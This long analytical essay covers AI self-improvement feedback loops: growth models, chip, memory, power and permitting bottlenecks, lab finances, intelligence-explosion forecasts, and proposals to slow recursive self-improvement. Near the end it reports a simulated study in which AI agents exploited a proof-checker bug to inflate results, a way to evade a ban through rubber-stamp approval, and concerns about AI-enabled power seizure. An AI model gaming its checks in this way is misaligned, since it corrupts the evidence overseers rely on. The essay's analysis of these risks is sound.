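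Other critics say the model gives AI too small a role. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reason to concentrate research on the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* accepts that bottlenecks matter but describes a model in which growth can still explode if AI takes on new tasks fast enough. If the feedback were only just strong enough to cause this, output might still take decades to respond.

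Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast income, which includes the value of teaching, nursing and entertainment. Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it into income, because goods that machines make in enormous quantities would become very cheap. Factories could therefore double every year while measured income grew much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including running a kindergarten and playing professional sport, neither of which would delay a data centre. They also include rewiring a renovated building, which is much closer to the work robots would have to master.

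Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. This is largely true of Jones and Tonetti, whose model produces explosive growth once machines take over the last weak links. But Binder's calculation starts from full automation and gives no reason to expect it. According to a comment on a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is.

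## Chips, power, money and permits as limits on growth

The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, with people still doing nearly all the physical work. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It has found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

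Better chips account for about half of the growth. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year. If the chips on sale improve at that rate, the number sold must also be growing about 1.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every 19 months. People are already expanding chip production at about the rate that Forethought's more cautious estimates give for robots, though they started from a small share of the world's most advanced factory capacity.

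Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI gets this figure by adding up the chips' maximum power and multiplying by 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. Actual use is lower because the figure assumes maximum power. Chips do about 40 per cent more work per watt each year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power requires about 1.8 times as much electricity each year. The largest working site in November 2026 was Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the site's computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts.

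### How long companies wait

| What a company needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| AI chips from existing factories | About 6 months |
| An advanced lithography machine | 12 to 18 months |
| One of the largest data centres | Under 2 years |
| A major fab upgrade | About 2 years |
| An American grid connection | 4 years on average |
| A new cutting-edge fab | 4 to 5 years |
| A solar, wind or battery project | About 5 years |
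| A new gas turbine | Backlog into the early 2030s |
| A transmission line | About 10 years |

*These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives the figures for turbines, power projects and transmission lines. The data centre itself is one of the quickest items in the table to build. Elon Musk's company xAI aimed to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026).

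The scarcest input changes from year to year. In late 2024 it was packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. TSMC expanded its packaging lines, and the shortage eased during 2025. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) reports a forecast that the remaining gap between supply and demand would shrink from 20 to 10 per cent during 2026. In October 2025, Sam Altman discussed energy as the binding constraint on building chips (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). A year later the worst shortage was in memory.

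### Lithography machines and fab capacity

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that ASML makes about 70 extreme-ultraviolet machines a year and should reach about 100 by 2030 (interview summarised in *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*). His figures imply that output will grow by only about 9 per cent a year. He also estimates that each gigawatt of AI chips takes 3.5 machines, so 70 machines support another 20 gigawatts if they make nothing else. ASML can't double its output just by hiring more people, because its suppliers of mirrors and lasers would have to double theirs too.

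AI companies have so far avoided this limit by outbidding other buyers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking chips. In principle, AI's use could grow ninefold without new fabs, but there is much less room on the newest processes. Patel says Nvidia alone has secured more than 70 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. Once AI companies have taken the wafers that phone makers would have used, they can get more only if someone builds more fabs.

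AI could help here by getting more out of existing machines. If 70 per cent of the chips on a wafer work and better process control raises that to 80 per cent, the fab makes 14 per cent more working chips with the same equipment. Such gains could arrive within months, but each can be made only once. Robots would help much later, since they would have to learn to assemble and adjust the lithography machines, which is among the most delicate work in the supply chain.

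### Memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the very fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025, partly because each chip now carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

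Collison asked Altman why memory makers had not responded to high prices by producing more. According to Constantin, Altman replied that "the invisible hand is failing right now". He said past gluts had nearly bankrupted the memory makers, which have been cautious about building new factories ever since.

The explanation is plausible, but it describes cautious memory makers rather than a broken market. A memory factory takes years to build and must then earn money for many more, and nobody knows how much memory AI will need in 2032. If demand falls short, the memory maker bears the loss, while the AI company can stop ordering. The remedy is for buyers to take on some of the risk, and large customers have reportedly already offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines.

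AI can reduce the need for memory more easily than it can increase the supply. Better software can store a model's numbers with fewer bits or keep less of a long conversation in fast memory. But companies tend to use the memory they save to run larger models or more agents, so the shortage may persist even as each task needs less.

### Turbines, transformers and the grid

Patel doesn't expect electricity to hold back AI in the United States. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, which summarises Patel's views, the country can add 20 gigawatts a year through gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades.

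That would be enough for now, but not for many more years at the present growth rate. If the power that AI chips need grows 1.8-fold a year from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, the world has to add about 24 gigawatts in 2026, 43 in 2027 and 78 in 2028. About 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. At that share, American sites would need another 17, 31 and 56 gigawatts in those years. An extra 20 gigawatts a year would cover the need in 2026 but little more than a third of it in 2028. Patel could still be right if the yearly additions themselves grow, which requires more turbines and transformers.

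Three companies make most large gas turbines. Like the memory makers, they have been through a glut, theirs in the early 2000s. Turbine blades need special alloys and slow, precise casting. The main limits on transformer production are the supplies of electrical steel and experienced workers. These industries are better suited to robots than lithography is, because much of the work is heavy, skilled manual labour on products that have changed little in decades.

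Many developers want to avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing their own turbines. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 still planned to generate all their power off the grid. But these developers often have to wait for turbines instead.

Data centres wait to connect to the grid partly because the utility must first study whether its lines and substations can carry the load. The studies for one project may change when another drops out. AI could speed up this work considerably because it is nearly all digital, but utilities would still have to build any missing lines. In Ohio, demand exceeded the local grid's capacity by so much that the utility AEP paused all new data-centre connections.

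Developers can also move to places with spare power. Epoch AI notes that companies favour states such as Texas, which has plentiful gas and fewer regulatory hurdles. Moving abroad helps less, because thirty gigawatts would be about 25 per cent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's.

### Workers, permits and neighbours

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that people underrate how quickly manufacturers of most data-centre components can respond to demand, and that labour might become the most acute shortage instead. Adding 100 gigawatts of data-centre capacity a year in the United States would occupy roughly half a million workers. If a quarter of them were electricians, they would make up nearly one in six of the country's 800,000.

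Training an electrician takes years, so in the short run higher wages mostly draw electricians from other projects. Site labour is only a small part of a data centre's cost, but robots could eventually relieve this labour shortage more directly than they could any other shortage. For the next few years, factory-built rooms and AI guidance for less experienced workers look more useful than robots.

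Unlike the other limits, permits depend on consent, so a town can refuse a data centre even if the developer has the money, workers and chips. Residents object to noise, water use, new power lines and, above all, the possibility of higher bills. Altman acknowledged the backlash at an investment conference in March 2026, saying "Data centers are getting blamed for electricity prices hikes," according to Fortune (2026).

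Whether the blame is fair depends on who pays for the new equipment. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for a data centre. If it recovers the money from all its customers, households pay part of the cost. If the data centre pays, and also buys enough power to help cover the grid's existing costs, other customers' bills could fall. Developers can weaken the objection by paying for the equipment or supplying their own power, though turbines near a town bring noise and exhaust.

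AI can draft a permit application or an environmental study in hours, but it can't speed up a public hearing or make residents want the project. Using robots to build the site might increase opposition, because construction jobs are among the main benefits a developer can offer a town, and there would be few of them.

### Collison's challenge

The waiting times largely support Collison's suggestion that permits and parts hold up data centres more than labour does. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, which doesn't address permits. His reply is a good answer for parts that are scarce because factories lack skilled workers, and transformers are the best example of these. It is weaker for memory, where the makers' caution matters more than their labour costs, and for lithography machines, which robots are furthest from being able to build.

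Altman expects this to take a long time, which makes the claim more plausible. Robots would first have to learn the work, and companies would then have to build or convert the factories. A robot-run turbine factory that opened in 2030 would be too late to supply a data centre planned for 2028. Until such factories exist, the production loop can speed up only as fast as today's suppliers choose to expand.

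### Data centres in orbit

Companies including Google and SpaceX have proposed putting data centres in space, where they would not have to wait for a grid connection or face objections from neighbours. In a suitable orbit, solar panels receive strong sunlight almost all the time. Generating a gigawatt would take about three square kilometres of panels that convert a quarter of the light into electricity.

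Heat is harder to get rid of in orbit than on the ground because there is no air or water to carry it away, so the satellites would have to radiate it. Radiating a gigawatt at 50°C takes roughly a square kilometre of panels that emit heat from both sides. This is possible in principle, but the panels add weight and require pumps and pipes.

The cost of a data centre on the ground limits how much a company can sensibly spend on putting one in orbit. An orbital site would need the same computing hardware, so it could save only the other $14 billion that a gigawatt costs on the ground, plus about $2.7 billion for five years of electricity. The company could therefore spend roughly $17 billion on making the spacecraft and launching everything. If the whole system weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt, or 20,000 tonnes, that would be about $830 per kilogram. Launch alone costs more than that on today's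 Falcon rockets. The calculation also leaves out repairs and radiation damage.

A company that could not get power on Earth at any price might accept the higher cost of orbital data centres. But these would not ease the shortages of memory and advanced wafers, so they would become attractive only if chips grew plentiful while power stayed scarce. Patel doesn't expect that this decade.

### How revenue pays for more compute

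Revenue already pays for compute on a large scale, and that compute brings in more revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That quarter's spending equalled nearly 60% of its revenue.

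Labs have to reserve compute before the revenue arrives and long before they know how many customers they will have. The November 2026 amendment to Anthropic's stock-market filing lists $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the listed commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

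If Anthropic paid the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. Whether it could afford this depends almost entirely on revenue growth. Revenue rose about 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, according to Fortune's November report on the filing. Another rise of that size would take it to about $100 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, these payments alone would exceed it.

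According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a lab that buys too much compute loses money on it, and one that buys too little turns customers away. Anthropic has already bought too little. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for compute. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is little evidence of whether the loop is working.

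Lenders have so far covered the gap between spending and revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors charged 8.5 per cent interest on the part without Broadcom's promise and 5.75 per cent on most of the rest.

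Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading labs. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from firms that rent out compute. Both may be right about different companies, since a small firm without Google or Broadcom behind it has to pay more to borrow. The guarantees would be weaker if Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed. The used TPUs would fetch little, and Broadcom's own sales would probably be falling just when it had to pay.

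Over a longer period, the size of the economy matters more than how willing lenders are. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Three more doublings would take it to $8 trillion, or about a quarter of annual US output. Investors would pay for that only if AI were already earning enormous sums or seemed certain to.

Labs also can't buy more chips than manufacturers make. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the world's computing capacity. A lab's spending can grow this quickly for a while if the lab takes a larger share of the world's chips or pays more for them. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) reported in March that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. When supply is this tight, part of each lab's extra revenue goes to higher prices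 instead of more compute, which weakens the loop across the industry.

### Supply or intelligence

Anthropic accepts that the supply chain, rather than the models, could limit AI progress. It names chip fabrication, grid expansion and the bandwidth of connections between chips as possible constraints, and says a sudden loss of compute or electricity could also slow progress. But it thinks a stall is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward trend.

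Those curves show that shortages have not stopped progress. They are weaker evidence about the future because they cover years when the supply of computing power grew at least 2.5-fold a year. If that growth slowed to, say, 1.3-fold a year, labs would have to get far more of their progress from better algorithms, and the curves can't show whether they would succeed.

The supply of compute already limits sales. Chiam and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone and would have added more with more compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Research may be less constrained than sales, because a lab can put its own research ahead of new customers. This protects progress in the short run but gives up revenue that would have paid for later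 compute.

Useful supply is also growing faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer systems have better memory and faster links between chips. Anthropic therefore has good reason to doubt that shortages will stop progress. But the production loop has much less room to speed up in the next few years. Even if an AI system designed a better lithography machine tomorrow, ASML and its suppliers would need years to build it in quantity, and chip makers would then have to install it in their fabs.

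## How fast the whole chain could go, and who could slow it

The production loop takes the longest, but Forethought considers it the most likely to accelerate once AI has taken over all the work. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates the odds of acceleration for each loop alone and for the loops together, and how far each could go before nearing physical limits. The figures date from March 2025, and Forethought calls them very rough.

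| Loops that AI has fully automated | Main time lag | Odds that progress accelerates | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adopt the technology and make new chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Production | Years, to build new fabs | About 80% | About 5, using energy available on Earth |
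| Software and chip technology | Months for software, longer for chips | About 75% | About 18 |
| All three | From months for software to years for fabs | About 90% | About 23 |

The odds apply only after AI has automated the work, and they leave out regulation and conflict, so the overall chance of an acceleration is lower.

### Where the odds come from

The 50 per cent figure for software is based on estimates of the returns parameter, r, some above 1 and some below, and later research has not settled which side of 1 it is on.

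For chip technology, Forethought starts from the industry's history, in which each doubling of research effort led to about five doublings of the computation a dollar buys. Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of components on a chip, gives a similar ratio. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely by Google DeepMind researchers, cites an estimate that sustaining that rise takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of effort for roughly 21 doublings of components.

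A return of 5 is far above the threshold of 1, but the effort behind it included test factories and costly equipment, and AI would at first supply only the thinking. If thinking accounts for less than a fifth of the return, the loop fades. Nobody has run a chip company with unlimited researchers and a fixed supply of test wafers, so any estimate of that share is a guess. Gains will also get harder as chips approach physical limits.

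The 80 per cent figure for production rests on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. That puts the loop at the threshold, and any improvement in the robots' design takes it above. Scarce minerals could bring it back down, but in the past better technology has more than made up for scarcity. The argument's weak point is its assumption of complete closure, which includes robots that can build lithography machines.

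Forethought's combined odds are judgements too. If the loops were independent and any one was enough, the odds would be about 83 per cent for software and chip technology and 97 per cent for all three. Forethought's lower figures make sense if the loops tend to fail together, for example because AI is poor at some skill they all need.

### Why the likeliest loop starts last

Copying a factory takes no new ideas, so the tenth copy needn't be harder than the first, whereas better algorithms get harder to find. Production is therefore more likely than software to keep accelerating. But the production loop can't start until AI masters mining, construction and precision manufacturing, and each round then takes years. Forethought expects chip research to fall between software and production. It is mostly mental work, but specialists learn much of it through apprenticeship, and their experiments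 need real wafers.

A loop that is slowing down can still grow faster than an accelerating one for years. Suppose that software efficiency first doubles in 3 months, and each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the last. Robots and factories first double in 2 years, and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Software would grow faster than robots and factories for almost nine years. By then it would have improved more than 50,000-fold, while the stock of robots and factories would have grown about 44-fold. In practice the loops would also help each other, since better software would make better robots.

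### How much room is left

The estimate of how much software could improve is the largest and has the weakest support. Forethought supposes that labs will use about 10^29 calculations to train the first AI that matches the best human experts. A person learns with the equivalent of roughly 10^24, so software that learned as efficiently as a person would need five orders of magnitude fewer calculations. Forethought then guesses that software could become another seven orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, which makes 12 in total. If training the first such AI took only 10^27 calculations, the total would be 10.

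Chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with the present kind of technology. The other four orders of magnitude would bring them close to Landauer's limit, the least energy physically needed to erase a bit of information, and nobody knows how to make such chips.

Energy limits production. Today's AI chips need about 30 gigawatts at full power, so 100,000 times as many chips of the same kind would need 3,000 terawatts. That is a little under 2 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, but more than 800 times the world's present electricity generation. People would almost certainly object to the land use long before the energy ran out. Forethought adds another nine orders of magnitude to this limit if industry could capture all the sun's energy from space.

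Recent jumps in ability like the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-3 (2020) have each taken about three orders of magnitude of effective compute. The software loop alone would have room for 12 orders of magnitude, or about four such jumps. At the recent pace of one doubling every three months, using up all 12 would take ten years.

Forethought suggests that progress could conceivably become 100 times faster, with effective compute doubling every day, because a lab can test some post-training improvements in a day. But Epoch AI estimated that the post-training methods it studied were equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much compute. Even a 30-fold gain would sustain daily doublings for only about five days. A longer run would need much faster training, or a steady supply of new methods that don't require faster training.

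### Three ways it could unfold

Forethought describes three scenarios it finds fairly plausible. In the gradual one, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress. All three loops together start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually reach doubling times of months or less. The early sign would be a lab where AI did nearly all the research but software efficiency still grew only about as fast as the stock of chips allowed. The speed-up would appear first in industry, as robots spread through equipment factories and new fabs took less time to build.

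In the bumpy scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, and then slows. The other loops start slowly afterwards. At first, a lab's models would improve much faster than its chips alone would allow. Then each doubling at a fixed amount of compute would start to take longer, and fabs would still take as long to build as before.

In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips, so the slower loops start driving progress before the software loop slows down. A sharp fall in the time needed to adopt a new manufacturing process or equip a fab, while software progress was still accelerating, would distinguish this scenario.

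The rapid and bumpy scenarios would look the same for the first several doublings. A government that waited until it could tell them apart might have only weeks or months left to act. The recent speed-up at Anthropic doesn't show which scenario the company is in, because its compute was growing too.

### Forecasts and their assumptions

Forecast dates depend heavily on the strength of the feedback. Burtsev models the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has roughly human-level ability, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Genewein and colleagues describe as more capable than large organisations of people. In the model, stronger feedback shrinks this interval from 72 years to less than six months. Strong feedback brings AGI forward by about 20 years but ASI by about 91, because much of its effect comes after AI reaches human level.

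Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there is at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. He puts the chance at 30 per cent by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

Clark relies mainly on the trend across many benchmarks. The best score on a test of reproducing published research from its code rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On a harder test, where agents fine-tuned small models to improve their scores, the models reached 25 to 28 per cent by April 2026, compared with 51 per cent for versions made by human researchers.

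Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas but argues, as Anthropic does, that most progress comes from patient engineering. The main doubt is whether AI can choose what to research, where its results have been weak. Clark's forecast is about who builds the successor, not how fast, so it could be right even if progress didn't accelerate.

Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. METR's latest figures fit this. If a time horizon of 27 hours keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 500 hours, or about three working months, in early 2028. Clark's forecast also agrees, but it isn't independent support, because Clark co-wrote the paper and both forecasts extend similar trends. Chan and colleagues also calculate that, after full automation, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months if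 r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed it.

In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast a robot economy within months of superintelligence. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave 2029 as his median date for AGI. He expected companies to convert car factories to make robots, while superintelligent AI coached unskilled workers through their phones. The robots would then build more factories and machine tools.

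Kokotajlo had recently moved his date to later than 2027, partly because a METR study found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. That reason is now weaker, because METR has since attributed most of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic to AI.

The claim about robots is harder to defend. Kokotajlo compares converting car factories to wartime production, but even that took years. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach one bomber an hour until 1944. Superintelligent managers would surely be faster, and they would start with existing factories. But car factories can't be converted to make lithography machines or advanced chips, so even if robot production took off within months, chip production might not.

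Genewein and colleagues don't give a date. They conservatively estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, or 1,000-fold in three years. They say nobody can rule out continued acceleration, but that self-improvement might also fizzle out. They also say the need to manufacture better chips would slow it, because AI can't speed up physical work without limit.

Progress could stall if tests stop measuring real improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which an AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. A loop that rewarded such results would produce higher scores without better AI.

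At the slow end, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may be a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues summarise their argument, AI's effects could be profound but no greater than those of the internet or smartphones, and gradual enough for societies to adapt. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, economic growth likewise rises only a little by 2075. Even Kokotajlo put the chance of a long plateau in AI progress at 10 to 20 per cent.

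Some of these disagreements are about facts researchers could measure. A lab could keep using the same chips and see whether its software still improved faster and faster. Trials on working sites will show whether robots learn skilled jobs in weeks or years.

Other disagreements are about which comparison to trust. Kokotajlo looks to wartime industry and to grass, which doubles in weeks, while Jones and Tonetti look to past automation. No experiment can show in advance which of these superintelligent AI would resemble. Some forecasts only seem to conflict because they are about different events. AI could build its own successor in 2028, as Clark expects, and still take decades to spread through the economy.

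### Waiting periods, pauses and bans

How fast the loops run will also depend on whether people choose to slow them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. The letter warns that automated research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for a slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't call for the slowdown itself.

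In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for labs to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

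The proposal would set a minimum time between generations in the software loop. Even if training took no time, a lab could complete at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. This would prevent the most extreme speeds, but it would not limit how much each generation improved, and the older models could continue doing research during the wait.

That helps explain why the expected delays are modest. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model. His middle estimates, taken from very wide ranges, are that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while research continued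 would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short, like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. If six more generations of Claude separated the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability, as Häggström supposes they might, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

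Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible, and also undesirable because it would delay AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states get ahead. Amodei also believes developers can build AI safely. The main question is how long safety research will take. A waiting period could make an important difference if a few extra months are enough, but it would mainly give labs practice at slowing down if the work takes ten years.

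Clark suggests that the number of generations might matter as well as the time between them, because the risk of failure accumulates. If a method for keeping AI aligned with human intentions works 99.9 per cent of the time in each generation, the chance that it has never failed is about 95 per cent after 50 generations but only 61 per cent after 500. With a 60-day wait between generations, 50 generations would take more than eight years. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects an error once it occurs, so the wait would help only if researchers used it to look for failures.

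Others object to who would set the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. But Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed system to slow research at every company except one it favours.

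In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that it is much too broad. The article also reports that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

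A narrower ban would still have to define what it forbids. AI already writes most of the leading labs' code, so a law against using AI to improve AI would forbid much of their ordinary work. A law against AI building a successor with no human involved would be easy to evade, because a lab could have an employee approve each step without understanding it. Amodei's waiting period avoids some of this difficulty by regulating when a lab may use a model, but regulators would still have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable.

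Any international limit would also need a way to catch cheating. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that governments could probably learn to track where most AI chips are and whether they are running, but that more research is needed on how to tell what the chips are doing. One idea is to ban training while allowing inference. This would stop a lab from training a successor, but AIs that do research could continue to design one, because running them is inference.

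### Human leverage over the chain

People also have power over the chain because it can't yet run without them. They supply the electricity, cooling and repairs that a data centre can't run for long without. They also supply new chips, but AI needs those only to grow. If TSMC stopped delivering them, a lab could still use its existing chips for years.

Outsiders have relatively little leverage over the software loop because it needs electricity and maintenance but no new factories. As AI does more of the research, the lab's own staff also become less able to stop the loop by refusing to work. Forethought expects the owners of the most chips and the best algorithms to control it. They would most likely be in the United States, and one company might get far ahead of the rest.

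Many more people could slow the physical loops. Forethought lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the countries with companies important to chip technology. ASML has no rival for its most advanced lithography machines, and the Dutch government already restricts their export to China. These controls have made it harder for China to produce advanced chips, but they have not stopped Chinese labs from building strong models. A supplier can have much more power over how fast a buyer grows than over how the buyer uses equipment it already has.

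Suppliers and workers also have reasons not to use their leverage. They earn money from the expansion, and those who refuse may lose business to others. Forethought expects the production loop to involve countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which can expand industry quickly and have more permissive rules. This would spread control more widely, but if one country refused new factories, they might be built elsewhere.

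Rising closure would weaken people's control over the network. A network with 95 per cent closure would still depend on imports, but it could stockpile them more easily. At steady output, a ten-year stockpile would take half a year's output. At 99.5 per cent closure, it would take only 18 days' output, and the network could then withstand a boycott for a decade.

Robots would also remove the leverage of the workers they replaced. The people building OpenAI's Abilene site could have stopped construction by walking out. Robots would not strike unless the AI controlling them refused to work. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo warned that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern that automating key government functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power.

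This gives governments a reason to set up controls before closure rises much further. As long as a few companies that depend on human workers make nearly all advanced chips, a government can require them to record where each chip goes. That would be much harder once automated factories in several countries could make both the chips and the machines that produce them.
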